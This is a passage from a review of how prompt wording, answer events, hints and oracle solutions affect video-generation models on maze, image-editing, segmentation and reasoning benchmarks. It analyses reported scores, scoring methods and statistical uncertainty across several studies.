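Training can raise maze scores substantially without a better prompt. Wan and colleagues trained a smaller version of Wan 2.2 on their own mazes, and the share of regular mazes in which it reached the goal rose from 6.9% to 76.4%. Li and colleagues trained the same model on 4,000 mazes, and it had an exact-match rate of 96% on new mazes of similar size and difficulty, using a close variant of the long prompt. So the low scores before training do not show that the prompt left out something essential. But training may have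 taught the model what this particular prompt means, and a differently worded one might not work as well.

After training, Li and colleagues also gave the model a new character, either by drawing it in the starting image or by describing it in the prompt, for instance as "a blue star". The model kept a drawn character and solved mazes with it nearly as well as before, but it often went back to the default character from its training when the new one was only described. The researchers publish no success rates for the descriptions, and the finding concerns the character's appearance more than the maze's rules.

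### Combining several conditions

Scores fall when a video has to meet several conditions at once. *MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for image and video generators, gives a maze video a score of zero unless the maze stays unaltered and the path reaches the target without crossing any walls.

The share of videos that meet all the conditions cannot be calculated from the rate for each condition alone. Suppose 70% of videos leave the maze unaltered, 60% cross no walls and 50% reach the target. If the conditions were independent, 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21% of videos would meet all three. But the share could be as high as 50%, if every video that reached the target also followed the rules, or as low as 0%. A low share is more likely when a model reaches the target by breaking the rules, as Wan 2.2 often did in Frozen Lake.

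In *MMGR*, Veo 3 had a combined score of 3.67% on 240 mazes across three difficulty levels, and Sora 2 and Wan 2.2 both scored 0%. Gemini 3 Pro, which gave its solutions as text, scored 59.33%.

Sora 2 thus appears to solve 75% of mazes in VR-Bench and none in *MMGR*. The difference in scoring matters a great deal, though it may not explain the whole gap because the mazes also differ. The 75% includes every video that ends at the goal, even if the circle went through a wall. A change in the prompt could also raise one score and lower the other. For example, a sentence that emphasized reaching the goal might lead to more videos that end there, but also more that cross walls.

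### How early the model settles on a route

Newman and colleagues also studied when a model chooses its route. The models they tested start from random noise and remove it in steps, working on all frames of the video together. At any step, a simple formula turns the unfinished video into an estimate of the final one:

x̂₀ = xₜ − t · v(xₜ, t)

Here xₜ is the unfinished video, t is the amount of noise left (1 for pure noise, 0 for none), and v is the model's prediction of the direction from the clean video to the noise. The estimate is blurry at first but already shows where the elf will move.

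The researchers measured the movement in each cell of the grid and compared the model's estimate of the video partway through generation with the finished video. On 4 by 4 mazes, the two were already 93% similar after 5 of Wan 2.2's 40 steps, where 100% means the same distribution of movement. The later steps mainly improved the video's appearance.

The starting noise largely determines the route. When the researchers added new noise to an unfinished video and let the model continue, the routes differed by at most 25% on their measure, compared with 68% for videos that began from different noise.

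Newman and colleagues did not vary the prompt, so any conclusion about wording is an inference. The model uses the prompt from the first step, and a reworded prompt can still change the route, but probably only within the first few steps. A request for fewer visual glitches could have an effect later.

One video per prompt is poor evidence because the result also depends on the starting noise. Even on the trivial mazes, 40% of attempts failed with the prompt unchanged. If one wording succeeds and another fails on the same maze, the starting noise may be the only reason.

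### Testing the wording alone

None of these five studies appears to test maze prompts that differ only in wording, so they leave open how much the success rate depends on the list of rules or on any single rule in it.

Researchers could run such a test fairly simply by starting with the long prompt and removing or adding one rule at a time, such as the rule that the goal stays still. They would use the same mazes for every version and report crossed walls, changed mazes, moved goals and arrivals separately, so that an improvement in one would not hide a decline in another. With an open model such as Wan 2.2, they could also use the same starting noise for each version.

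Comparing two prompts on 50 mazes, with ten videos per maze for each prompt, would take 1,000 videos. If the videos were independent and the success rate were around 20%, the difference in success rate between the prompts would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points would be just large enough to detect.

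## Image edits and segmentation: saying what must not change

A prompt for an image edit has to keep almost everything in the scene unchanged, whereas a maze prompt has to protect the walls and the goal. If a user asks for a red fire hydrant, the street, the passers-by and the camera angle should stay the same. Video models are awkward to use for such edits because they are trained on clips in which things move and must generate several seconds of video. A model may turn the hydrant red but also let the camera drift or make a pedestrian walk down the street.

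Wiedemer and colleagues report a strong bias towards animated scenes, and one of their 62 short tests relies on it. The starting image is a well-known puzzle picture in which black blotches hide a Dalmatian, and the prompt specifies only a static camera. Anything that happens in the scene is added by the video model, or by the language model that may rewrite the prompt. The researchers counted all 12 videos as successes, but the same kind of addition would be an error in an image edit.

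### Correct edits and clean edits

The researchers looked for such errors on 30 random images from Emu-edit, a set of pictures with written edit instructions. For each image, they rated one video from Veo 2 and one from Veo 3. The prompt began "Create a smooth, static animation that slowly" and continued with the edit, such as changing a hydrant's colour. It then told the model to change nothing else and not to use zooms, pans or dolly shots (where the camera itself moves).

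Three people judged the videos on two measures. Fidelity is the share of videos with the correct edit, and precision is the share with the correct edit and no unintended changes. The difference between them is the share in which the model made the correct edit but also changed something it shouldn't have. For example, if 20 of 30 videos had the correct edit and 12 of those had no unintended changes, fidelity would be 67%, precision 40%, and the difference 27 percentage points.

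Wiedemer and colleagues found that Veo 3 was especially good at preserving details and textures. They think video models could become highly capable editors if unwanted movement by the camera and by people can be better controlled. The prompt already prohibited both, but evidently that was not enough.

The test cannot show how much they helped, because every video used the same template. The test also used only 30 images, so a measured rate of 50% has an exact 95% confidence interval of 31% to 69%.

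### Ways to control the motion

Five of the seven pieces of prompting advice in the same paper deal with unwanted motion or its consequences.

| Device | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name what must stay the same | Veo alters other parts of the picture to make the scene livelier | Symmetry prompts, but only together with "instantly" |
| Rule out camera movement | The view zooms, pans or travels | One pair of symmetry prompts, with no visible effect on the best-frame score |
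| Ask for an instant change | Visual errors appear during the transition | Symmetry prompts, but only together with an order to keep the pattern |
| Provide a "motion outlet", such as a spinning ball | Veo keeps changing the scene after solving the task | An observation, with no comparison |
| Ask for a signal of completion, such as a glowing red dot | It is unclear which frame contains the answer | Advice, with no comparison |

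The motion outlet gives the model something harmless to move. In one test, Veo 3 had to find a symbol in a grid, turn its cell red, and then show a spinning colour wheel in the corner. Wiedemer and colleagues observed that such a wheel can "freeze" the solution and show that the task is complete. Veo 3 succeeded in 4 of 12 videos, but there is no success rate without the wheel for comparison. The wheel also suits puzzles better than edited photographs, where it is itself an unintended change that someone has to crop out.

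A completion signal could help with the choice between best-frame and last-frame scoring. A program can select the frame in which the red dot appears without knowing the correct answer. This works only if the model draws the dot at the right moment, because a dot that appears too early would make a correct video count as a failure.

The advice to ask for instant changes conflicts with the researchers' own Emu-edit prompt, which asks for a slow change. Each choice has a plausible drawback, since an instant edit leaves the model almost the whole clip to fill and a slow one may be incomplete when the clip ends. The researchers do not compare the two on the same edits.

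Some edits in the 62 short tests worked with few of these devices. When the starting image contained doodled instructions, the prompt was only "Changes happen instantly", and all 12 videos succeeded. Turning a selfie into a professional headshot worked in 5 of 12 videos with no constraints in the prompt. The prompt for colourising a photograph did rule out camera movement, but it rarely worked. Each result comes from a different task and a single picture, so the differences are weak evidence of what the devices do.

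Veo 3 can also keep a scene still while the camera moves when the prompt describes both, at least on the one picture tested. The task was outpainting, in which the model invents what lies beyond the edges of a picture. The prompt called for a rapid zoom out with everything in the scene frozen, and all 12 videos succeeded.

### Green and white backgrounds

The paper's most direct comparison of two prompts is on segmentation, the task of marking the pixels that belong to each object. In the prompt, the background of a photograph fades to one colour, then a different flat colour covers each object in turn. Wiedemer and colleagues tested one version with a white background and one with a green background. They used the same 50 photographs for both, each with one to three large objects, and made ten videos per photograph with each version.

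The score is the overlap between the model's coloured area A and the correct area B:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Intersection over union is the number of pixels in both the object and the area the model coloured, divided by the number in at least one of them. If an object covers 10,000 pixels, and the model colours 9,000 of them plus 1,000 outside the object, the score is 9,000/11,000, or about 0.82.

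Veo 3 scored 0.74 with green and 0.66 with white. These are best-frame pass@10 scores, which here means the best overlap the model reached in ten attempts, averaged over all pictures, rather than the share of pictures solved. The researchers report that green was consistently better and suggest that the widespread use of green screens may be why. A model that has seen many people in front of green screens may have learned to separate a subject cleanly from that colour.

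The scoring program is another possible explanation. It assigns each pixel to the coloured area with the closest hue. Unlike green, pure white has no hue, and software often records its hue as zero, the same value as red. Some white background pixels could therefore be counted as part of an object and lower the overlap, even if the video looks right to a person. Testing a magenta background would help separate the two explanations, because magenta has a clear hue but is not a common screen colour. If magenta scored as well as green, the scoring program would be the more likely cause.

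Veo 3 matches Nano Banana's score of 0.73 when both prompts ask for a green background, but falls behind when its own prompt asks for white. Veo 3's 0.08 gap between the two colours has no reported margin of error, but both colours were tested on the same photographs, which makes the gap more trustworthy than a comparison across different pictures.

Sometimes the scoring method dictates the background colour. In the animal-counting test, the prompt specifies a white background because the program converts the last frame to greyscale and separates light areas from dark ones. A green background could make the program miscount even if the frame showed the correct number of animals.

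The same problem affects image editors. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026) compares three of them on several vision tasks and attributes some failures to the artificial colour formats that the scoring requires. One of them, LongCat, leads on two of three depth tests, where the scoring can correct for an imperfect brightness scale. It struggles with surface normals (the directions in which surfaces face), which it has to show in a fixed colour code. A low score on such a task can mean that the model misread the scene or that it did not follow the format.

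### Describing an edit as a change over time

Instructions for image editors often describe only the finished picture, for example "A photo of a sitting dog". Such an instruction doesn't specify what should happen in a video that starts with a standing dog. Two research groups therefore had a vision-language model rewrite each instruction as a change over time.

In *Pathways on the Image Manifold*, Rotstein, Yona and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the starting image and the original caption and had it write a prompt of one short sentence, for example describing a dog that gradually lowers its back legs until it sits. They instructed GPT-4o to keep the camera static unless movement was absolutely necessary and to leave out unnecessary details. The video model CogVideoX then made a 49-frame clip, and GPT-4o picked the earliest frame that completed the edit.

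In *Are Image-to-Video Models Good Zero-Shot Image Editors?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the video model Wan 2.2 with much longer prompts, of 100 to 130 words. Their rewriter describes the sequence of changes, what stays the same and what the final frame looks like. When the edit is to add a hat to a cat, the rewritten prompt describes a faint outline appearing on the cat's head and gradually becoming a hat, while the lighting and background stay unchanged.

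Both groups compared the original and rewritten prompts on TEdBench, a set of edits in which objects move or change shape. Text match measures how well the edited image fits the original caption, and source match measures how closely it resembles the starting image. Both scores come from CLIP, a model that compares images and text.

| Study | Prompt | Text match | Source match |
|---|---|---|---|
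| Rotstein and colleagues | Original caption | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| | Rewritten | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Original caption | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| | Rewritten | 0.65 | 0.96 |

Text match rose in both studies. The gains look small, but the six editing methods that Rotstein and colleagues compare on this benchmark all score between 0.60 and 0.63. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the rewritten prompt affected text match more than any other component they removed or changed.

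However, a higher text match does not always mean a better edit. Rotstein and colleagues also built a test of human poses that includes real photographs of the target pose. These photographs, which are the correct answers, had a text match of 0.61, while their method's edits scored 0.03 higher, at 0.64.

The comparison methods add some uncertainty. Rotstein and colleagues picked the best of 15 attempts by hand for each image, so the difference between typical attempts may be larger or smaller than the one they report. Zhang and colleagues report a single run with fixed random seeds.

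Rewriting the prompts hardly changed the source match, even though Zhang and colleagues' prompts specify what should stay the same. This may understate the benefit, because a failed edit that leaves the picture unchanged also gets a high source match. If the rewritten prompts led to more successful edits at the same source match, they may have protected the rest of the picture better. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of describing a process from the effect of the added constraints and details.

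Both groups still saw unintended changes. Rotstein and colleagues mention shifts in perspective from camera motion. Zhang and colleagues report changes of viewpoint and damage to areas outside the edit, especially for small edits to style or colour. On ImgEdit, a benchmark of general image edits, their method scored 2.19 overall, against 4.20 for OpenAI's GPT-Image. Their rewriting instruction may contribute to the viewpoint changes, because it encourages the language model to mention zooms, pans and other camera movements where relevant.

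A supplement to the conference version of *Are Image-to-Video Models Good Zero-Shot Image Editors?* (2026) describes two further failures. Some edits remain incomplete because the gradual change takes longer than the 32-frame clip. In others, the rewriter adds details nobody requested, and the video model draws them. When the original caption is "A photo of a horse" and the picture shows a zebra, the rewritten prompt specifies a chestnut coat and a long, flowing mane.

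Choosing a different frame can also limit unwanted changes without rewording the prompt. Rotstein and colleagues compared the frame GPT-4o chose with the last frame of the video. The chosen frame scored higher on text match (0.63 versus 0.61) and was closer to the starting image on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference. The gain in text match was nearly as large as the gain from rewriting the captions.

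Describing a process may matter less for some models and tasks. Rotstein and colleagues sharpened a blurred photograph with the video model Runway Gen-3 by describing a camera coming into focus. They found that such tasks needed longer, more descriptive captions. Wiedemer and colleagues told Veo 3 to unblur the image and keep the camera still, and all 12 videos succeeded. But Google's prompt rewriter may have expanded that short command before Veo 3 received it.

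### A study in which phrasing made little difference

By contrast, Kulikov, Paiss and colleagues (2026), in *Versatile Editing of Video Content, Actions, and Dynamics without Training*, report that precise phrasing has only a marginal effect on their video-editing method, DynaEdit, as long as the meaning stays the same. The user supplies one prompt that describes the original video and another that describes the desired result.

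The evidence for this consists of two edits with five pairs of prompts each. In one, an astronaut on Mars picks up a flag while a companion keeps walking. In the other, a helicopter shines a light on a town at night. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the alternative prompts, which range from terse notes to full sentences. The researchers judged that the results looked similar but give no scores. Even if all ten videos counted as independent successes, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 69% to 100%. Two scenes are also weak evidence about the other edits in the 71-video test set, so the paper's statement that its choice of phrasing does "not affect the performance of the method" is too strong.

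The finding may still be right for this method. The prompts are close to true paraphrases, unlike many of the symmetry prompts or the rewritten edit instructions, and a similar-looking result is a much looser standard than a grid with no wrong cells. DynaEdit also has a whole video to guide it, where an image editor has only one frame. At each step, it calculates the direction of the edit as a difference between two predictions:

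edit direction = v(target prompt) − v(source prompt)

Here v is the model's prediction of how the video should change at that step. In the tested pairs, the target prompt repeats most of the source prompt and adds the edit, so the effects of a style change in both prompts may partly cancel out. Kulikov and colleagues do not test this explanation, and this cancellation would not occur in a model that receives only one prompt.

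Their experiments also show that unwanted camera movement can come from random noise. They edited a video of a train three times with the same prompt, changing only the noise in the first step. The three results had different camera movements and train speeds, though the edit required neither to change. DynaEdit reduces this by trying five noise samples in each of the first three steps and favouring those whose predicted result is closest to the original video. Gemini 3 Pro rated DynaEdit's preservation of the original content at 4.50 out of 5, compared with 4.07 for the earlier method FlowEdit at the same guidance settings. Part of that gain may come from DynaEdit's other new component, which makes the noise more consistent between steps.

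## Asking for a different event: sorting numbers, finding targets and joining dots

The alternative prompts in the DynaEdit study described the same scene in different words, and the results looked similar. Geirhos and colleagues instead gave Veo 3.1 alternative prompts that kept the problem but changed the answer event (how the video shows the answer). On one task, the success rate rose from 4% to 86%.

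### Twenty alternatives for each task

The comparison covers four tasks: number sorting, target search, dot joining and the bucket test. In the sorting task, the starting image shows three two-digit numbers. In the original prompt, they have to "pop and disappear" one at a time, smallest first. In target search, two blue circles have to glow. The image also contains four red circles and four blue squares, so neither colour nor shape alone is enough to identify the targets. In the dot-joining task, a line has to connect each pair of circles of the same colour.

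The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, the original prompt and some sample images and had it propose 20 new prompts for each task. They instructed it to preserve the reasoning problem, avoid giving away the solution and look for events that a video model might handle better. To encourage variety, they also showed it its earlier proposals, but not how well those had worked. The images stayed the same, and every prompt ended with the same sentence ruling out camera movement. Veo 3.1 then generated ten videos per image for each prompt.

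| Task | Images | Videos per prompt | Original prompt | Alternative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting three numbers | 5 | 50 | 4% | Best prompt: 86% |
| Target search | 5 | 50 | About 3–4% | Better, but on average less so than changes to the picture |
| Joining dots | 6 | 60 | About 3–4% | Generally still low |
| Ball and buckets | 10 | 100 | 57% | No substantial improvement |

The difference between the best sorting prompt and the original is far too large to be noise. The best prompt succeeded in 43 of 50 videos (86%; exact 95% confidence interval 73% to 94%), and the original in 2 of 50 (4%; 0.5% to 14%). The 86% is probably a little too high because it was the best of 20 scores, but 20 equally poor prompts would be very unlikely to produce a score like that. A bigger weakness is that all 50 videos come from five sets of numbers, so the intervals are a poor guide to how the prompts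 would do on other numbers or layouts.

A typical alternative did much worse than the best one. Geirhos and colleagues also tested 20 variants per task that changed both the prompt and the picture. On sorting, the best variant scored 82% and the average was 24.5%, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points. If all 20 had been equally good, samples of 50 videos would have given a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so the variants did differ in quality. The best and average scores were 12% and 2.5% on target search, and 6.7% and 1.4% on joining dots. On these two tasks, the average variant did no better than the original prompt and picture. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of changing the text alone, because the pictures changed too.

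The baseline also depends on the images. Veo 3.1 scored 57% on the ten bucket images in this comparison but 41.3% on the full set of 100. The ten may be easier than the rest, although the scoring method also differed.

### Same problem, different event

The paper lists ten of the 20 alternative prompts for each task. All ten sorting prompts ask for a different event rather than rewording the original. Instead of popping, the numbers jump, burn, turn green, fall off the screen, glow, flip over, glitch or become too blurred to read. In one prompt a red circle appears around each number, and in another a line connects the numbers in order.

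The rest of the sentence hardly changes. Seven of the ten prompts keep the original phrase "one at a time, in numeric order" and the instruction to start from the smallest. The target-search prompts are even more uniform, as all ten name the two blue balls (or "circles", in one case) and change only what happens to them: they bounce, smoke, fade away or double in size. Because the description of the problem stays nearly constant, these lists come close to a controlled test of the answer event. They provide very little evidence about whether Veo 3.1 is sensitive to synonyms or sentence structure.

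The bucket test leaves less room to change the requested event. The ball's path is the answer, so every prompt has to ask for a ball, or something like one, to roll down and land in a container. Gemini kept this event and changed the story around it, turning the white circle into a hailstone in a gutter, a gumball in a machine or a boulder on a cliff. The picture remained a line drawing, and none of these stories helped substantially. This is consistent with the gain in sorting coming from the new event rather than the new wording, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one task with a much higher starting score.

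A new event can also make a task harder. In one dot-joining prompt, each pair of circles must grow until their edges touch while their centres stay in place. Circles that aren't close together may cover others before they meet. In another, the circles in the bottom row must slide sideways until each is under its match, which may require them to pass through one another. A model could match every colour correctly and still fail to draw either event, so the low scores on this task are poor evidence about whether Veo 3.1 can match colours.

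### What the 4% measured

One interpretation of the sorting result is that the original score badly understated what Veo 3.1 can do. Every version requires the same three numbers in the same order. If the numbers disappeared one at a time in a random order, the order would be right in one video out of six, or 17%. A score of 86% is far above that, so the system must have worked out the order in most videos. (Google's prompt rewriter, rather than Veo 3.1, may have done the ordering.)

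The original 4% is below the 17% expected from removing the numbers in random order. If every video had shown a clean sequence in random order, a set of 50 would contain two or fewer successes only about 0.7% of the time. A fixed habit, such as always removing the numbers from left to right, could also produce a very low score, depending on how the five images were arranged. But it seems more likely that many videos failed before the order mattered, for instance because the numbers vanished together or changed shape. Geirhos and colleagues observed that objects in abstract scenes often appear, disappear or change shape at random. This is a particular problem when the prompt asks the model to show its answer by making objects disappear, because an accidental disappearance counts as a wrong move.

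The calculation is less informative for target search. A random choice of two objects out of ten would be right about 2% of the time, so the original score of 3–4% is close to chance. Veo 3.1 may have failed to find the targets, or found them but failed to make only those two glow.

The other interpretation is that the prompts set different tasks, because some events are harder to draw than others. Geirhos and colleagues found direct evidence of a drawing problem in an image generator, Nano Banana 2. On the original bucket sketches, with the best prompt for each format, it was right 58% of the time when it named the bucket in words but only 37% when it drew the ball in its final position. Chance is 33%. They conclude that the model's physical reasoning is better than its pictures suggest. Video models probably have a similar problem, since He and colleagues found that they often fail to show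 a complete solution even when the prompt describes it in full.

Some events are also harder to score. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the videos for the sorting, search and dot tasks, and it wrote the scoring rules for each alternative at the same time as the prompt, so the standard for success changed with the event. One set of rules, apparently for a retro-game version of the sorting task, marks a video as incorrect if the numbers fade out smoothly instead of popping, even if the order is right. This conflicts with the judge's general instruction to be lenient about visual flaws.

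Timing may also matter, because the judge saw one frame per second and could miss a number that jumps and lands back in place between two frames. A number that turns green and stays green is much easier to catch. The chance of succeeding by luck also varies. A finished line through three numbers looks the same whichever end it started from, so a judge looking only at the last frame would accept a random line a third of the time instead of a sixth.

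Scoring errors are unlikely to explain most of the gap. A person checked 216 of the videos, including 140 made with alternative text prompts, and agreed with the judge on 124 of those 140. The judge never passed a video that the person failed, so its errors only lowered scores. An error rate of about 11% is small next to a gap of 82 points. However, the paper doesn't report error rates for individual prompts, so the judge may have been especially strict with "pop and disappear".

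The two interpretations are compatible. The 4% score may be about right as a measure of whether the system can produce the particular video that the original prompt describes. But it greatly understates the system's ability to put three numbers in order, so it would be a mistake to report it as a measure of that ability.

A simple control could show how much of the difficulty lies in the event. Researchers could colour the numbers in the same pictures red, blue and yellow, and ask for them to pop in that order. The model would no longer need to compare the numbers, but it would still have to draw the popping. If Veo 3.1 still failed nearly every time, the popping would be the cause. Separate scores for the order and the event would also help. Geirhos and colleagues report neither this control nor separate scores.

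### Editing one concept at a time

The 20 alternatives change whole events, so they cannot show which words matter. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues adapted a method from *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026). An atomic concept edit adds, removes or replaces a single idea in a prompt. Replacing "man" with "woman" counts as one edit even though "his" must also become "her".

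After many such edits, a language model writes a list of good and bad strategies, which Kalibhat and colleagues call a constitution. A language model then uses the list to predict which edits will succeed, and the list is revised after wrong predictions. This raised prediction accuracy from 80–82% to 91–92% for three image generators, and from 55–69% to 67–78% for four language models solving maths problems. The list can therefore capture real regularities, at least for those models. Kalibhat and colleagues note that they assume a reliable automatic scorer and cannot separate the model's weaknesses from the scorer's.

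The video version used much less data. Geirhos and colleagues edited the original prompt in up to six ways, each result in up to five ways, and each of those in up to three. That allows 6 + 30 + 90 = 126 edited prompts per search, but they generated only three videos per prompt, one for each of three images. Even if one prompt succeeded on all three videos and another on none, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.1.

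With so few videos per prompt, useless edits can look helpful. Suppose no edit made any difference and every prompt had a true success rate of 4%. The chance of at least one success in three videos would be

1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%,

so about 15 of the 126 prompts would appear to beat a prompt that had scored zero. A language model asked to explain the successes would probably find something that those 15 had in common.

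The search procedure also introduces a bias. It edits a prompt further only if the prompt has scored too low, and some of those low scores are bad luck. The next version will therefore tend to score higher even if the edit did nothing (regression to the mean). Retesting each edited prompt and its predecessor on new videos would remove this bias.

### Lessons that conflict

The rules for text prompts come without success rates, and several of them point in opposite directions.

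| Change to the prompt | Listed as helpful | Listed as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| "Both" in place of "the two" | In the main text, with no task named | Target search |
| Geometric or technical nouns | Target search, in place of everyday nouns | Joining dots, where "dots" is preferred to "circles"; sorting, for formal mathematical terms |
| More elaborate verbs | Sorting, if they describe how the numbers move or vanish | Target search, if they are formal; joining dots does best with "link" or "join" |

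The conflicting advice about "both" is the hardest to reconcile. Of the three original prompts, only the one for target search contains "the two", so the main text and the appendix are probably discussing the same task. In the main text, Geirhos and colleagues give the change from "the two" to "both" as an example of replacing formal or abstract language with something more direct. In the appendix, they warn that replacing an exact number with "both" or "a pair of" often makes it harder for the model to identify the right objects. Each explanation sounds reasonable, but they conflict, so explanations of this kind are not reliable without a larger test.

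Choosing the noun that fits the picture, whether plain or geometric, might resolve the conflict over nouns. The target-search prompt calls the targets "balls", but the picture shows flat circles, so a geometric noun would be more accurate. The dot-joining prompt already says "circles", and "dots" fits the picture equally well. Geirhos and colleagues do not test this rule.

Verbs are a milder case, because a verb can be descriptive without being formal. "Burst", for example, is more descriptive than "disappear" and just as common. A user would still struggle to apply the advice, since the rules recommend more descriptive actions for one task and the most common verb available for another.

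Other rules are more consistent across tasks. Unusual technical synonyms, such as "identically hued" for "same-colored", do badly in the lists for both sorting and joining dots. Added detail about how something should happen is listed as harmful for both target search and joining dots. These are sensible defaults, but a language model wrote all of these lists, so their agreement is limited support. The model may have repeated the common advice to keep language model prompts plain and concise.

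Geirhos and colleagues ran a second search for each task, guided by the learned rules. They also changed the score that counted as success, so comparing the number of successful prompts in the two rounds would not fairly test the rules. They do not report whether rules learned on one task help on another, so it is unclear whether the rules would work as general prompting advice.

### Prompting advice tested on new tasks

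*Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026), a robotics study, provides a stronger test. It examined two models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Each phrase was run 50 to 72 times or more in simulation, and many of the comparisons changed a single word or phrase.

Some effects held across tasks and models. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the success rate by 19 points for one model and 56 for the other. Others reversed, as when adding "purple" to an instruction about an aubergine raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. Both effects come from many more runs than the three videos per edit in the Veo search, so conflicting lessons can reflect real differences as well as noise. But Watts and Cui did not correct for the number of comparisons. They tested 426 pairs of phrases on one of the models, and about 21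 significant differences would be expected by chance.

They then had a language model derive 10 to 20 rewriting rules from 5,453 scored combinations of task and phrase, and tested the rules on twelve new tasks. The success rate rose by 16% to 27% in relative terms, depending on the type of instruction and the model that applied the rules. When Claude applied the rules to instructions written by ordinary people, the success rate rose from 23% to about 28%. Part of that gain came from rewriting itself, because the derived rules were only 11% better than a single generic rule.

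In a second experiment, Watts and Cui first asked for rules that held on every task. The list changed few instructions and improved nothing. When they asked for rules that helped on average, the success rate on familiar tasks rose from 93.6% to 97.8%. Prompting advice can therefore be useful even if it fails on some tasks, but researchers who rely on it for a particular task still have to check it on that task. The advice may also depend on the type of model. *Promptception* (2025), which covers 61 types of prompt for models that answer questions about images and video, gives separate principles for proprietary and open models.

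For video models, the evidence for trying several events that could show the answer is much stronger than for choosing any particular synonym. A researcher who can afford 200 videos of the sorting task would probably learn more by testing four different events with 50 videos each than by testing 66 small wording changes with three videos each.

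## Prompts that contain the solution, hints or examples

None of the alternative sorting prompts given to Veo 3.1 stated which number was the smallest. If a prompt does include the answer, the model only has to show it, so a high score no longer proves that the model can solve the problem. Such prompts are still useful for finding out why a model fails, because a model that produces the wrong video even when given the answer must have some problem besides finding it.

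### Telling the model the whole solution

He and colleagues tried this on part of their benchmark, VGI-Bench. Its 27 tasks include leaving a maze, packing a bag and untangling cables. Each task has 30 instances, ten at each of three difficulty levels, for a total of 810. The starting images look like photographs. In the maze task, for example, a toy car has to drive between low walls to a red square.

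The researchers wanted tasks that were difficult but possible. They tested several leading models on two of the easiest instances of each proposed task, and kept the task only if at least one model succeeded and at least one failed. Every model may still fail the harder instances.

The automatic judge rates progress towards the goal as 0, 0.5 or 1. It also gives each rule a score of 1/(x + 1), where x is the number of times the video breaks that rule, and averages these scores. The final score is the progress rating multiplied by this average. If the car reaches the goal but the layout of the maze changes once, one of the five maze rules scores 0.5 and the others score 1, so the video gets 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If the car stops halfway, it breaks the rule about stopping on the red square, so with no other violations the video gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

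For seven of the tasks, He and colleagues wrote oracle prompts, which put a step-by-step solution before the original goal and rules. One maze prompt lists the moves "down, down, right, right, right, down". Another prompt, for sorting pieces from dark to light, specifies which piece goes into which slot and in what order.

The oracle-prompt experiment included Veo 3.1, Wan 2.7 and HunyuanVideo 1.5, and excluded commercial systems whose built-in prompt rewriting users cannot control. The oracle prompts improved the scores of some models, especially the commercial ones, but the gains were limited. HunyuanVideo 1.5 gained particularly little and was also the weakest of the three on the full benchmark, scoring 19.1 overall, compared with 32.0 for Veo 3.1 and 35.7 for Wan 2.7.

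### Finding a solution and drawing it

A simple model shows what such a result can reveal. Suppose a video succeeds only if the model first finds the solution and then draws it:

success rate = P(finds the solution) × P(draws it, given the solution)

If an oracle prompt guarantees that the model knows the solution, the success rate with that prompt equals the probability that the model draws a known solution correctly. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeds 20% of the time with the original prompt and 30% with the oracle prompt draws a known solution correctly 30% of the time. With the original prompt, it therefore finds the solution 0.20/0.30, or about 67%, of the time. Always finding the solution would raise its original success rate by only 10 percentage points, while always drawing a known solution correctly would raise it by about 47.

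The limited gains in VGI-Bench fit this pattern, but the calculation assumes that the model understands the written solution. To follow "down, down, right", a model must match each word to a corridor in the picture, and it could fail at that even if it could draw the route. He and colleagues therefore blame both poor instruction following and poor simulation of physics.

Some solutions are also hard to write down. The published oracle prompt for untangling cables has two hands lift one cable over the other at each crossing. It does not specify which cable to lift or which crossing to start with, so the model still has to work out much of the solution. A failure on this task is weaker evidence of a drawing problem than a failure on a maze whose prompt lists every move.

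The written solution may also need to take effect early in generation. A study by He and colleagues compared unfinished videos from four open models at pairs of generation steps, using 117 task instances. At every stage, a wrong solution became correct in at most 0.9% of comparisons. Changes from one wrong solution to another were far more common, reaching 24.8% between steps 10 and 20 of 40. This agrees with Newman and colleagues' finding that models settle on a maze route early. If the moves listed in the prompt do not shape the first few generation steps, later steps are unlikely to fix the route, although neither study tested this with oracle prompts.

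### Hints in words and in the picture

A hint gives less help than a full solution. *MME-CoF-Pro* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models on 303 problems in 16 categories, with and without hints. A text hint describes the key steps of the task. For eight of the categories, the study also used visual hints, which were boxes or arrows drawn on the starting image. The rest of the instructions stayed the same.

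The main measure is a reasoning score, the average percentage of required steps that a video completes. A consistency score measures whether the content stays coherent from frame to frame. The table shows changes in percentage points. The visual hints cover fewer problems than the text hints.

| Model | Reasoning score without hints | Change with text hints | Change in consistency with text hints | Change in reasoning score with visual hints |
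|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 55.9% | +4.2 | −0.2 | – |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 55.9% | +3.4 | +2.4 | −2.5 |
| Sora 2 | 49.9% | +7.4 | −2.4 | +4.3 |
| Seedance 1.0 Fast | 37.5% | +3.1 | −2.4 | +5.5 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 35.7% | +2.6 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Cosmos Predict 2 | 28.6% | +7.9 | +0.9 | +6.0 |
| Kling 2.1 | 13.8% | −0.4 | 0.0 | +3.1 |

The last column has no figure for Veo 3.1 because its published scores without hints match those of Seedance 1.0 Fast in six of the eight categories, which is probably a copying error.

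Text hints raised the reasoning scores of six models by at most 8 points. If the scores of individual videos had a standard deviation of 35 points, the difference between two averages of 303 videos each would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. The gains for Sora 2 and Cosmos would then be fairly clear, but gains of about 3 points could be noise.

The hint may also reveal part of what earns points, because it describes key steps and the judge checks whether the video completes key steps. This makes it more striking that the gains are small. The score was compared with human ratings on only ten videos, where the correlation was 0.61 (p ≈ 0.06).

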